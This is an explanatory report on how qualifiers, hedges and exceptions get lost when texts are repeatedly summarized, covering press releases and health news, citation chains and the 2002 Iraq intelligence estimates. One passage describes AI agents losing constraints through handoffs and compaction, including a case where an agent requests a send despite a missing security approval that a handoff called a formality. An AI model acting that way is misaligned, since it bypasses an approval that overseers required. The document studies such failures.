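# Loss of hedges, qualifiers and exceptions under repeated summarization

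## What counts as losing a qualifier, and how is it measured?

When people summarize, paraphrase or retell a text, they often keep its claims but drop the words that limit them. For example, they leave out that a result was found in mice, or change "may reduce" to "reduces". Researchers have studied this in science journalism for over a decade, mostly by comparing news stories with the papers they report. They now study it in language models too, because people increasingly use these models to summarize.

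An invented research sentence gives an idea of what there is to lose:

> In adults over 60 with high blood pressure, the drug may lower the risk of stroke if patients take it every day, except in those with kidney disease.

Suppose three writers restate it in turn, each seeing only the version before.

1. "The drug may lower the risk of stroke in older adults with high blood pressure who take it every day; doctors may want to bear kidney disease in mind." The age limit has loosened from "over 60" to "older". Kidney disease no longer rules anyone out.
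2. "A daily dose of the drug lowers the risk of stroke in older adults." The "may" has gone, along with high blood pressure and kidney disease.
3. "The drug prevents strokes." Age and the daily dose have gone, and a lower risk has become prevention.

Each writer could defend their own edit, but a woman with kidney disease who read only the third version would not know that the original sentence excluded her.

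### What a qualifier is, and how it goes missing

A qualifier is any wording that limits a claim or an instruction. In the sentence above, "may" is a hedge, which makes a claim less certain, as do "suggests" and "possibly". "In adults over 60 with high blood pressure" is a scope limit, which restricts the people, places or times a claim covers. "If patients take it every day" is a condition, which must be met for the claim to apply, and "except in those with kidney disease" is an exception, which excludes a case from a general claim. A caveat states a limitation separately from the claim, as in "this study cannot show cause".

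Even a verb's tense can limit a claim's scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) point out in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* that "the drug lowered the risk" describes one sample of patients, while "the drug lowers the risk" extends the claim to current patients.

Instructions have qualifiers too. A constraint is a part of an instruction that limits what the recipient may do, such as "do not send this before security approves it". Constraints matter most for AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a browser or a file system to work through a task in many steps. An orchestrator is an agent that divides up a task and assigns the parts. A subagent carries out one part, often with only the orchestrator's message to work from. A handoff is a message like this one, which passes on a task or its results without the full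 history. Agents also undergo compaction, in which a short summary replaces the older part of the working history so that the history fits the model's input limit. Handoffs and compaction are both restatements, and a constraint can be lost in either.

The most obvious way to lose a qualifier is to delete it. A qualifier can also be replaced with a looser one, as when "over 60" becomes "older". Or a writer can replace a limited claim with a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantity, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". Generics leave the reader to infer the quantity. In Peters and Chin-Yee's example, "children like sweets" may refer to some children, most or all. When the language models in their tests broadened a claim, they most often did it by using a generic.

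A qualifier is demoted when it stays in the text but no longer limits anything, as happened to kidney disease in the first restatement. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing in a handoff between agents. The handoff mentions a missing security approval but calls it a formality, so the next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send anyway.

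Losing a qualifier produces two kinds of error. Overgeneralization occurs when a restated conclusion covers more people, cases or times than the source supports. Certainty inflation occurs when a restatement expresses more confidence than its source. Either can occur without the other. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paper that reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting. In the retelling, fathers became "parents", adolescents became "kids" and the correlation became a causal claim. But the retelling also added a "could", so it expressed less certainty than the paper, and a measure of certainty alone would rate it as the more cautious text.

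### When an omission is fair

A qualifier should count as lost when leaving it out would lead a reader to believe or do something that the source does not support. Counting missing words cannot show this by itself, because a summary that kept every qualifier would be close to a copy of the original. A doctor writing to a colleague about a 70-year-old with high blood pressure and healthy kidneys can leave out the age limit, the blood pressure and the exception without misleading anyone. The same shortened sentence is dangerous in a leaflet for all patients.

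Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be sound. Generics make difficult material accessible, and scientists have to generalize from samples to learn anything. Still, they judge a summary against its source text and do not ask whether the source's own conclusions were warranted, because a user who asks only for a summary wants to know what the text claims. A summary can therefore be unfaithful even if what it says is true, and it passes if it accurately restates a paper's exaggerated claims.

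Almost all the measures below compare wording, and only a few assess what readers believe or do. Much of their error comes from this focus on wording.

### Coding claims and counting hedges

The oldest method is to have people grade the strength of a claim in the source and in the restatement. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) did this for 462 university press releases, the papers behind them and 668 news stories. It graded claims from correlational studies on a seven-step scale. The lowest two steps are no statement about a relation and an explicit denial of one. The next five, from weakest to strongest, say that wine "is associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it and "increases" it. A press release or story counts as exaggerated if its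 main claim sits higher on the scale than the paper's. The team also graded advice to readers and how far animal results were extended to humans, and searched separately for caveats. When two coders graded the same text, they agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). The work took three to four hours for each set of paper, press release and news.

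Coders probably agree so well because the scale follows fixed phrases, but ordinary readers do not divide up those phrases in the same way. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study and cite later work in which readers did not consistently tell "is associated with", "linked to" and "might increase" apart. A move between those phrases counts as exaggeration on the scale but may not change what a reader understands. For this reason, the randomised trial *Claims of causality in health news* divided claims more coarsely, into strongly causal and cautious. Readers can also be misled when the scale records no exaggeration. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people take "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean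 that X causes Y, so they can draw the wrong conclusion even when a reporter copies the paper's wording exactly.

Advice is harder to code than causal claims. Bratton and colleagues imagine a study that links chocolate to a lower risk of disease. If a careful press officer adds that people should not overindulge, this counts as an exaggeration under the coding scheme because the paper contained no such advice.

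Yes-or-no codes can't measure how far a summary broadens a claim. In Peters and Chin-Yee's case-by-case count, a summary overgeneralizes only if it contains a generalized conclusion and its source does not. Of their 200 abstracts, 108 already contained one, so a summary of any of those could broaden the claims further without adding to the count.

Counting hedge words takes far less work, since a computer can do it from a word list, but it works badly. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, had trained annotators rate how certain scientific findings sounded and compared the ratings with the number of hedges. The correlation was 0.55, which means that hedge counts account for about 30% of the variation (0.55 squared). They give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship",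 which expresses strong doubt but contains no word on the hedge list. A simple statistical model that used the frequencies of hedge words did no better than chance at predicting ratings outside its training data.

In the same dataset, annotators labelled fewer than 10% of the conditions they found as uncertain. A measure of certainty may well not detect the removal of a scope limit or a condition like "if patients take it every day", which sounds quite firm.

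### Asking which text sounds more certain

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define certainty distortion directly. Let $c(x)$ be the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, from 0 to 1. Then for each pair of source and restatement

$$\delta = c(\text{restatement}) - c(\text{source}).$$

A restatement preserves the certainty of the source if $\delta = 0$, inflates it if $\delta > 0$, and deflates it if $\delta < 0$. The certainty distortion of a set of pairs is the share with $\delta \neq 0$, which is the sum of an upward share ($\delta > 0$) and a downward share ($\delta < 0$). These shares don't depend on the size of each shift, so a slight change in tone counts as much as the loss of every hedge.

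Nobody can observe $c$, and scoring each text separately and subtracting the scores failed. One existing classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it, which leaves almost no room to detect a change. So Belem and colleagues estimate the sign of $\delta$ by comparing the two texts directly. They show both to a language model (OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini) without saying which is the source, and ask which communicates the main finding with greater certainty, on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. They ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and treat contradictory answers as a tie.

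To validate this judge, they recruited people online, kept 129 annotators after quality checks, and had each compare 20 pairs from a pool of 240. Agreement among the annotators was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (like kappa, alpha is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement). The model's rankings correlated with the human consensus at 0.47, higher than the average annotator's correlation of 0.34 with the consensus of the others.

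A score of 0.47 beats a typical annotator, but typical annotators are noisy, so I would not read it as accuracy. I would put little trust in the judge's verdict on any single pair and more in rates over hundreds of pairs, provided the errors don't all go in the same direction. An earlier control test, which used a simpler three-way choice, gives some idea of the noise. The judge recognized 99 of 100 pairs in which the researchers had deliberately weakened the certainty and 91 of 100 in which they had strengthened it. But it also reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equal, 9 of them upward and 4 downward. If those pairs really were equal, a distortion rate in the low teens could be mostly noise, while a rate of 60% could not. A large excess of upward over downward shifts is also better evidence than the total number of shifts, since random error should produce about as many of each.

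Some of the disagreement seems to come from the question itself. When three of the researchers labelled 150 of the control pairs, their kappa was about 0.74 where the certainty had shifted and 0.22 where it had not. People can spot a real change in certainty but cannot agree on whether "may serve" is firmer than "could function as". Training also helps. Pei and Jurgens reached an alpha of 0.67 on single sentences after an hour of instruction and several practice rounds.

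### Matching claims and recovering rules

All these comparisons require first finding the two sentences that report the same finding, which is a separate task in a long article. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) introduced SPICED, a dataset of 6,000 pairs of findings from papers, news and tweets. Annotators rated 3,600 of the pairs from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same). Software that compares sentences by general similarity often misjudged whether the findings matched. It scored one pair at 0.88 out of 1 because both sentences concerned the sweetener erythritol and belly fat, but annotators gave that pair the lowest rating.

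A sentence can match its source closely and still lack its qualifiers. Wright and colleagues told annotators to ignore phrases such as "The scientists show...", which are one place where writers express certainty. Wührl and colleagues therefore took closely matched pairs from SPICED and had people label causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism separately. Agreement was again low, with a kappa of about 0.2 for causality and for generality. Matching can also miss a caveat, because a limitation stated in its own sentence may have no counterpart in the summary. Belem and colleagues add a matching step when they measure whole documents, but they say they have validated only the sentence-level version against human judgments.

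For instructions, researchers can apply something closer to the test of fair omission by checking whether a recipient who has only the summary could still follow the rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to mark each constraint as preserved, dropped or contradicted. A constraint counts as preserved if its substance is recoverable, even if the wording has changed completely. An absent constraint counts as dropped even if the agent's current work seems unlikely to involve it, because later work might. *Governance Decay* (2026) also uses a model to check whether a rule survives in the summary, and finds that survival predicts whether the agent obeys the rule.

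Such a judge has to be strict about demotion. If it counts any mention of a rule as survival, it will pass a summary that reduces an approval to a "formality". *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests whether agents both retain side constraints and follow them after compaction, so it doesn't rely on the text alone. Behavioural tests can also miss a loss, because an agent that has lost a rule can go a long time without meeting a case where the rule applies.

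## What is lost between a research paper, its press release and the news?

Health research is usually restated twice before it reaches the public. A university or journal summarizes the paper in a press release, and journalists then write stories from the release. *When Medical News Comes from Press Releases* (Taylor, Long and colleagues, 2015) traced the news coverage of a single paper, which reported a modest link between processed meat and pancreatic cancer. Of the 312 news reports it found, over 85% appeared to draw on three texts: the journal's press release, a BBC story and an article on NHS Choices, a British health information site. Many were word-for-word or moderately edited copies, and most did not name their source.

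A reporter who works only from the release cannot restore a qualifier that the press office left out. Researchers can compare the paper, the release and the story to tell whether the press office or the reporter dropped a qualifier.

### Exaggeration in university press releases

Sumner and colleagues made this comparison with the 462 health-related releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. Each release led to between zero and ten of the 668 news stories. For causal claims, they compared the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion with the title and first two sentences of the release or story, because news writers put their main claims first. Reservations later in the release or story therefore did not affect the grade.

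The team looked for three kinds of exaggeration, checking for each only in the releases where it could occur. They checked for exaggerated advice in 213 releases where the paper, the release or a news story gave advice. They counted advice as exaggerated if it was more explicit than the paper's or addressed the reader more directly, as when a suggestion for doctors becomes a tip for the public.

For causal claims, they used 182 releases about observational studies, in which researchers record what people do and what happens to them without assigning treatments. Even when such a study finds that wine drinkers get more cancer, it cannot easily show that wine is the reason.

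The remaining code covered 105 releases about work on animals, cells or computer simulations, where exaggeration means omitting a limit on the scope of the findings. The team's examples include "a pregnant mother's stress level affects the brain of her unborn baby", which leaves readers to assume that the mothers were human.

| | Advice | Causal claims | Animal or cell results applied to humans |
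|---|---|---|---|
| Releases with exaggeration | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News stories with exaggeration | 36% | 39% | 47% |
| Stories with exaggeration, after an exaggerated release | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| Stories with exaggeration, after any other release | 17% | 18% | 10% |

In each group, at least a third of the releases went beyond the paper before journalists wrote about it. Scientists share responsibility for this because universities usually draft releases with them and issue them only with their approval. In a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases were exaggerated.

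The news mostly followed the release. The association was strongest for animal and cell research, where the odds of exaggeration in the news were 56 times higher after an exaggerated release (95% confidence interval 15 to 211). That estimate rests on only 115 stories about 48 releases and is very uncertain, but even odds 15 times higher would be a very strong association.

### How much arrives with the release

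The causal-claim figures can be worked through as a chain of two steps. Imagine 100 releases with one story each. Exaggeration appears in 33 of the releases, and 81% of the stories on those releases contain it too, which makes about 27 stories. Of the 67 stories on the other releases, 18% exaggerate anyway, which makes about 12 more:

$$0.33 \times 0.81 + 0.67 \times 0.18 \approx 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.39$$

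So 39% of the stories exaggerate, and in roughly two thirds of those (27 of 39) the exaggeration was already in the press release. This illustrative calculation assumes that every release gets equal coverage. That is nearly true in this sample, where the third of releases that exaggerated drew 92 of the 261 stories, or 35%. The result also matches the 39% that the coders found.

Journalists sometimes remove exaggeration as well. In the example, six of the 33 exaggerated releases lead to a story that stays within the paper's claims. Another twelve stories exaggerate where their releases did not, so the total rises only from 33 to 39. Journalists may still add more exaggeration than these counts show, because a story that goes even further than an exaggerated release does not count as a new case.

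An outside opinion may help a journalist notice a problem. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, combined the 2011 stories with 185 Dutch ones from 2015. The odds of causal exaggeration were 2.6 times higher in stories without a fresh quote from an independent expert. Only about 7% of stories in each country had such a quote. A reporter with time to call an expert may also have time to read the paper, so the quote itself may not explain the difference.

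If all 100 releases were accurate, and journalists treated them as they treated the accurate ones in 2011, the share of news stories that exaggerate would fall from 39% to 18%. Accurate releases would therefore prevent a little over half of the exaggerated stories, not two thirds, and only if exaggeration in releases causes exaggeration in the news.

### Other releases, other years

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) applied the same coding to 534 journal press releases from 2011, with 582 news stories. The releases came from the *Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science*, *Nature* and four specialist *Nature* titles. In 2019, Bratton and colleagues repeated the university study with 348 releases from the same 20 universities, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. Two people coded every item and settled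 their disagreements.

The results for causal claims were these:

| | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases with exaggeration | 33% | 21% | 27% |
| Stories with exaggeration, after an exaggerated release | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Stories with exaggeration, after any other release | 18% | 26% | 16% |
| All stories with exaggeration, as coded | 39% | 38% | 49% |
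| All stories with exaggeration, by the two-step sum | 39% | 37% | 34% |

In all three samples, about four in five stories repeated the exaggeration when a release contained one. The other figures varied more between samples. Journal releases were exaggerated less often than university releases, but the news about the journals' papers was no less exaggerated. By the two-step sum, only 45% of the exaggerated stories about journal releases got their exaggeration from the release. Some of the rest may have copied a university release, since universities often issue their own release on a paper that the journal also promotes. Scientists tend to have less say in journal releases, so the lower rate of exaggeration in those releases is evidence against the common belief that scientists restrain press officers.

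For 2014–15 the sum falls well short of the rate in the news. It would reach 49% if about half the stories concerned exaggerated releases, which made up only 27% of releases. That could happen if a few exaggerated releases drew many stories each. Bratton and colleagues tested only whether a release got any coverage, and exaggerated and other releases were about equally likely to get it (57% and 56%). Their statistical adjustment for several stories on one release may also contribute to the gap.

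The findings for the other two codes did not replicate equally well. For advice, the 2011 association disappeared. Stories exaggerated the advice 49% of the time when the press release had exaggerated it, and 60% of the time when it had not. Because sensible advice can be coded as exaggeration, neither the 2011 association nor its later absence should be given much weight.

For animal and cell research the association held (72% against 9%), but exaggeration in university releases fell from 36% to 21%. Bratton and colleagues think a change of policy explains the drop. Researchers and press officers had told them that some releases didn't mention animals, to avoid revealing where universities kept them. In 2014 most of the universities signed a national agreement on openness, which committed them to mention animal research in press releases. If they are right about the cause, many of the scope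 limits were missing for reasons other than hype, and a shared rule was enough to restore some of them.

Press offices may also have become more careful with causal claims, at least for a while. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) compared releases from the six months after the 2014 study appeared with releases from the same months a year earlier. The releases came from the 20 universities and the *BMJ*, which had published the study. The researchers removed references to the year so that coders would not know which period a text came from, and they counted only "can cause" and plain causal statements as overstatements. Excluding papers that already made such claims left 98 releases and 322 stories.

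Overstatement in press releases fell from 28% to 13%. The confidence intervals are wide (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%), and a similar analysis of the 2011 releases gave 19%, so overstatement may just have been unusually high in 2014. Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, which could be due to chance.

Bratton and colleagues show why a real improvement in press releases would be hard to see in the news. They assume that about 70% of stories are overstated when the release is, and 15% when it isn't. The fall in overstated releases from 28% to 13% should then reduce the share of overstated stories only from about 30% to 22%. The share of those overstated stories that got the exaggeration from the release would drop from 64% to 41%, so more of the remaining exaggeration would start in the newsroom.

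### Does the release cause the exaggeration?

All these studies are observational, so they cannot prove that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news. A press officer and a journalist could independently overstate the same striking but cautiously worded result in the same way. Journalists copy extensively from releases, so this is unlikely to explain the whole association, but it could explain part of it.

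Coding errors are another concern. Coders in the 2011 study had high agreement overall, but for the exaggeration code Bossema and colleagues report 89.5% agreement for releases and only 75.4% for news stories. Random disagreement of this kind would weaken an association, whereas underrating the claim in a paper would strengthen it by making both the release and its stories look exaggerated. The replication used two coders throughout and found the same pattern, which makes such errors a less likely explanation.

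Studies with other judges give more mixed results on news stories. Brechman, Lee and Cappella (2009), in *Lost in Translation?*, compared 23 press releases on cancer genetics with 71 news stories. They expected the stories to present genes more firmly as causes than the releases did, but found no clear trend. The releases often already lacked qualifying details. In *Distorting Genetic Research about Cancer* (2011), the same researchers had 40 graduate students in genetics judge the claims against the original papers. The students rated claims in the releases as more faithful than claims in the news. Journalists can evidently make a claim less faithful without making it sound stronger.

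The best test is the randomised trial *Claims of causality in health news*, the first to change real press releases systematically and follow them into the news. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers their drafts shortly before release, and 312 entered the analysis. The researchers assigned each draft at random to one of four groups:

- For 64 drafts, they suggested a headline and main claim that fitted the evidence. This meant "may increase" or "is associated with" for an observational study, and "increases" or "can increase" for an experiment.
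- For 79, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause. For observational studies this was a caveat, for example that the results did not allow anyone to conclude that wine caused the cancer.
- For 80, they suggested both.
- For the 89 control drafts, they suggested only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press office could accept, edit or refuse each suggestion. Two coders then coded 2,257 news items without knowing the group or the final wording of the release. They judged whether each claim fitted the study's design, so misreading the paper's wording could not make both the release and the news look exaggerated.

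The researchers compared the groups as assigned, which keeps the benefit of randomisation. They also compared releases by what they actually contained when they went out, which is again observational.

| | As assigned: suggestion made / not made | By content: present / absent |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that fitted the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main news claims that fitted the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
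| News with a statement about cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the difference in headlines is statistically significant. The groups differed too little for the trial to detect much, because many drafts were already careful and press offices turned down about four in ten of the suggested statements. Main claims fitted the evidence in 91% of final releases with a suggestion and 82% of those without. Statements about cause appeared in 40% of releases with a suggestion and 17% of those without.

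Even so, the small differences are about what we should expect if the wording of the release affects the wording of the news. Suppose a causal statement in the release really raises the chance of one in the news from about 1% to 20%. The suggestions put such statements into an extra 23% of releases, so the groups should differ by about 4 percentage points ($0.23 \times 0.19$). They differed by 5. For main claims, the same calculation gives a difference of about 2.5 points ($0.09 \times 0.28$), and the actual difference was 2. These are rough estimates from uncertain numbers, and chance could also have produced both differences. But the randomised results fit the view that journalists take much of their wording from the release, and they give no reason to think the stronger associations are spurious.

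### Do caveats cost coverage?

Press officers and scientists often worry that caution will put journalists off, or that journalists will cut the caveats anyway. In combined data on university and journal press releases from 2011, Sumner and colleagues found a caveat in only 14% of those that made claims about causes or correlations from observational studies.

Journalists cut many of the caveats in press releases, but a caveat was still far more likely to reach readers if the press office had included one. When the release had a caveat about such a claim, 46% of the stories had one too, compared with 10% when it did not. In the trial, where the suggested statements were more explicit than usual, only 20% of stories carried one when the release did. Most of those statements were in the body of the release and not in quotes, which may have made them easier to leave out.

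Caveats did not appear to reduce coverage in the 2011 data. Releases with a caveat about a causal or correlational claim got into the news 63% of the time, against 47% for releases without one. Releases with a caveat about advice got in 48% of the time, against 56% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the trial, when releases were compared by content, those with a statement about cause also got into the news more often, at 66% against 52%. However, press offices may be more likely to add a caveat when they already expect a lot of interest, so the caveats may account for none of the extra coverage.

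The randomised comparison avoids that bias, but it is weak evidence that adding a statement about cause doesn't reduce coverage. Of the releases for which the researchers suggested such a statement, 53% got coverage, compared with 56% of the others, and the difference was not significant. But the suggestions led to an added statement in only 23% of the releases. If each added statement had cut a release's chance of coverage by 13 percentage points, the groups would have differed by 3 points, as they did in the trial. The trial therefore can't rule out a drop in coverage large enough to matter to a press officer.

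Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of a caveat, because the caveats were not chosen to suit the stories. Trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and whether they included a caveat. Neither detectably affected the trainees' choices, which they most often explained by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. Journalists in a working newsroom might choose differently.

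There is somewhat more reason to suspect that exaggeration slightly increases news coverage. For causal claims, 57% of exaggerated university releases from 2011 got coverage, compared with 50% of the others. For journal releases, the figures were 66% and 49%. Neither difference is significant on its own. Simply adding the two samples together gives coverage for 57 of 95 exaggerated releases (60%) and 124 of 251 others (49%). In the Netherlands, Schat and colleagues studied 129 releases and found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news, with a confidence interval that only just excludes no effect (1.02 to 2.04). The Dutch result matters because nearly all the other figures come from one group at Cardiff University.

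However, journal releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the rest (34% against 53%), and among the 2014–15 releases, coverage was almost the same whether or not causal claims were exaggerated. Exaggeration clearly isn't necessary for coverage, and any advantage is probably modest. In the trial, making headlines and claims fit the evidence did not visibly reduce coverage, since 55% of releases were covered with or without the suggestion to do so.

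### Does the paper already overstate?

Using the paper as the standard can count a justified claim in the press release as exaggeration because the paper was too cautious, or miss an overstatement that the release repeats from the paper. Sumner and colleagues expected overstated papers to be the more common problem, because researchers are under pressure to publish and have little reason to undersell their work.

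There is good evidence for that view. Bratton and colleagues found that about 40% of the 168 observational papers behind the 2014 and 2015 press releases they studied already made causal claims. Some of these claims may be right, since some observational studies can support a causal conclusion, especially if they are large and other researchers have repeated them. But a release that repeated a causal claim from its paper could not be counted as overstating the paper.

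Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, judged papers by their methods instead. They worked down a list of the health news shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015 until they had 50 papers and 64 news articles about them. Their 21 reviewers all had graduate training in health or quantitative research. Two reviewers independently rated how well each study could support a general claim about cause, and how strongly the paper and the news worded that claim. A third then made the final judgment.

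The reviewers rated 70% of the studies as low or very low in their ability to show cause and effect. They thought the language was too strong for the evidence in 34% of the papers and 48% of the news articles. They also found that 58% of the news articles misreported the study's question, results, intervention or population.

These levels depend heavily on the method. When Haber and colleagues compared the separate ratings for language and evidence instead of using the reviewers' direct verdicts, the shares rose to 42% of papers and 67% of news articles. The first two reviewers gave a paper's language the same grade on a three-grade scale only 47% of the time. The sample also consists of the most shared stories, which may be the most overstated.

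The news used stronger causal language than the paper in 55% of cases, matched it in 39% and used weaker language in 6%. Careless rewording alone would weaken claims about as often as it strengthened them, so the direction of change is more convincing than the levels.

Randomised trials can support causal claims, but their authors can still oversell the treatment. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) looked for "spin", meaning an emphasis on a treatment's benefits beyond what the results support. They examined 70 press releases, the matching abstracts and 41 news stories. Only four of the stories contained spin when the paper's abstract had none. Most of the spin in the news stories was therefore already in the abstracts, and a press officer who copied an abstract faithfully would have repeated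 its spin.

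## How do tentative claims harden in citation chains and official reports?

Scientists also restate earlier findings in a sentence or two when they cite them, and later authors may take their wording from the citation without going back to the original paper. Over the years, everyone in the field can come to treat a tentative claim as known. Often the hedge should be dropped, because experiments have since confirmed the claim. But a claim can also harden because people keep repeating it, and a reader who sees only the latest version cannot tell which has happened.

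### How a statement sheds its qualifying phrases

*Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) describes this hardening from inside a laboratory. Latour, a philosopher, spent two years observing a group of brain-hormone researchers at the Salk Institute in California, much as an anthropologist observes a tribe. They told him their main aim was to produce papers. He could not follow the chemistry, so he used grammar to sort the statements he read and heard into five types, from the most speculative to the most fact-like.

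| Type | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture, usually at the end of a paper or in private talk | Someone "has suggested" that a part of the goldfish brain inhibits the release of a hormone |
| 2 | A claim whose wording draws attention to the evidence or the lack of it | A chemical change is "unlikely", but "little experimental evidence" supports the point |
| 3 | A stated relation with a comment or reference attached | Oxytocin "is generally assumed to be produced by" particular nerve cells |
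| 4 | A bare relation, as in a textbook | "Ribosomal proteins begin to bind to pre-RNA soon after its transcription starts" |
| 5 | Something so familiar that nobody states it | What a "grid test" is |

One scientist mentioned the grid test in an argument about drugged rats, and a colleague from another field asked what it was. The speaker, surprised, explained that a rat on certain drugs stays where it is on a vertical wire mesh, while an untreated rat climbs down.

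Latour and Woolgar use the word "modality" for a statement about another statement, such as "is generally assumed". Many modalities are hedges, but others are references, dates or credits to the discoverer. Removing the modality turns a type 3 statement into a type 4 statement, as when "The structure of GH.RH was reported to be X" becomes "The structure of GH.RH is X". Latour and Woolgar describe scientists as trying to persuade colleagues to drop the modalities from their claims and use the claims as established fact. Colleagues can also make a claim more tentative. One referee called a paper's conclusion "premature" and gave three references, which reduced a fairly firm claim to a conjecture.

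Latour and Woolgar warn against judging a statement's status by its wording alone. Depending on the context, a reference can weaken a claim by reminding readers that particular people made it and could be wrong, or strengthen a claim that would otherwise look unsupported.

Some of the hardening they saw came from new evidence, when a second, independent observation agreed with the first. One scientist wrote that other laboratories had now confirmed his original observations on the hormone somatostatin, and his earlier claim moved up from type 2 to type 3. The group treated instrument readings similarly. It might dismiss a single peak on a chart as noise, but when the same peak appeared again under conditions the scientists regarded as independent, they concluded that a real substance had caused it.

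### Repetition without new evidence

Citations can make a claim look much better tested than it is. Latour and Woolgar traced the citations of a paper from the laboratory they studied, which reported that a synthetic version of a natural substance suppressed growth hormone in rats. Between 1974 and 1977, 53 papers cited it 62 times. By their count, 31 of these used its conclusion as a fact in an introduction. Four papers confirmed it with new data, and one questioned a test behind one of the figures.

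Researchers did nothing wrong by borrowing the conclusion. The paper had its own data and built on four earlier articles, and nobody can repeat every experiment they cite. But those 31 uses added no evidence, so a reader who took them as 31 endorsements would be far too confident in the conclusion.

The problem is worse when there was little evidence to begin with. In the *BMJ* in 2009, Greenberg traced one biomedical belief through the network of papers citing each other about it, and described how a hypothesis came to be accepted as fact through citation alone. *Micropublications*, which proposes a machine-readable format for scientific claims and their support, credits him with showing that citation distortion is common. However, his study can show only how one belief gained authority, not how often the same thing happens elsewhere. It also cannot show that the belief is false, since a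 poorly supported hypothesis may still be right.

Larger-scale evidence suggests that errors pass from one citation to the next. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) uses an automated measure of citation fidelity, or how faithfully a paper reports an earlier finding, on 13 million citation sentence pairs. When a paper had reported a claim with low fidelity, later papers that cited both it and the original were even less faithful to the original. Citing the original therefore doesn't guarantee that a paper's wording came from it.

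The comparison is only quasi-causal, because nobody assigned authors to read a bad citation. The result supports the view that authors inherit each other's distortions, but it does not show how many of those distortions are lost hedges, because a citation can have low fidelity without making the claim stronger.

### Iraq: judgments built on judgments

Government reports can harden claims in a similar way. Two official inquiries into the intelligence on Iraq had access to both the secret and the public versions of the assessments. In October 2002, while Congress debated military action, the US intelligence agencies produced a classified joint assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD), called a National Intelligence Estimate, and published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's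 Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two papers with each other and with the underlying intelligence.

The committee found that much of the uncertainty had disappeared before anyone wrote for the public. It describes a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new assessments mainly on old ones without passing on the doubts. In its example, analysts took the presence of a tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they assessed that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That assessment became the main support for another, that Iraq had restarted production and had stockpiled up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. Readers of the estimate could not tell how little direct evidence supported these assessments.

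An invented calculation shows how much doubt can vanish this way. Suppose analysts would give each of three steps a 70% chance of being right, provided that the step before it was right. The chance that all three hold is then

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34.$$

If each new assessment treats the previous one as settled, readers will think the final conclusion has a 70% chance of being right, twice the correct figure. This can happen even if no analyst exaggerates their own step.

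Some of the estimate's judgments were already unhedged. It stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", and the white paper repeated the sentence exactly. The committee concluded that analysts could reasonably have suspected that Iraq kept some old weapons but did not know enough to write "has". Comparing only the two papers would not reveal this overstatement, just as comparing a press release with the overstated abstract it copies would not reveal the abstract's error.

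### What the white paper left out

Other judgments did become firmer between the estimate and the white paper.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Concealment | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
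| Chemical stockpile | "We have little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500, much of it added in the last year | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Drones | Probably for delivering biological agents, though Air Force intelligence disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for delivering biological agents |

The Air Force's dissent mattered because its intelligence branch had primary responsibility for technical analysis of drones. The branch thought the aircraft's small size suggested a reconnaissance role. Readers could infer from "most analysts" that someone disagreed, but not that the dissenters were the specialists.

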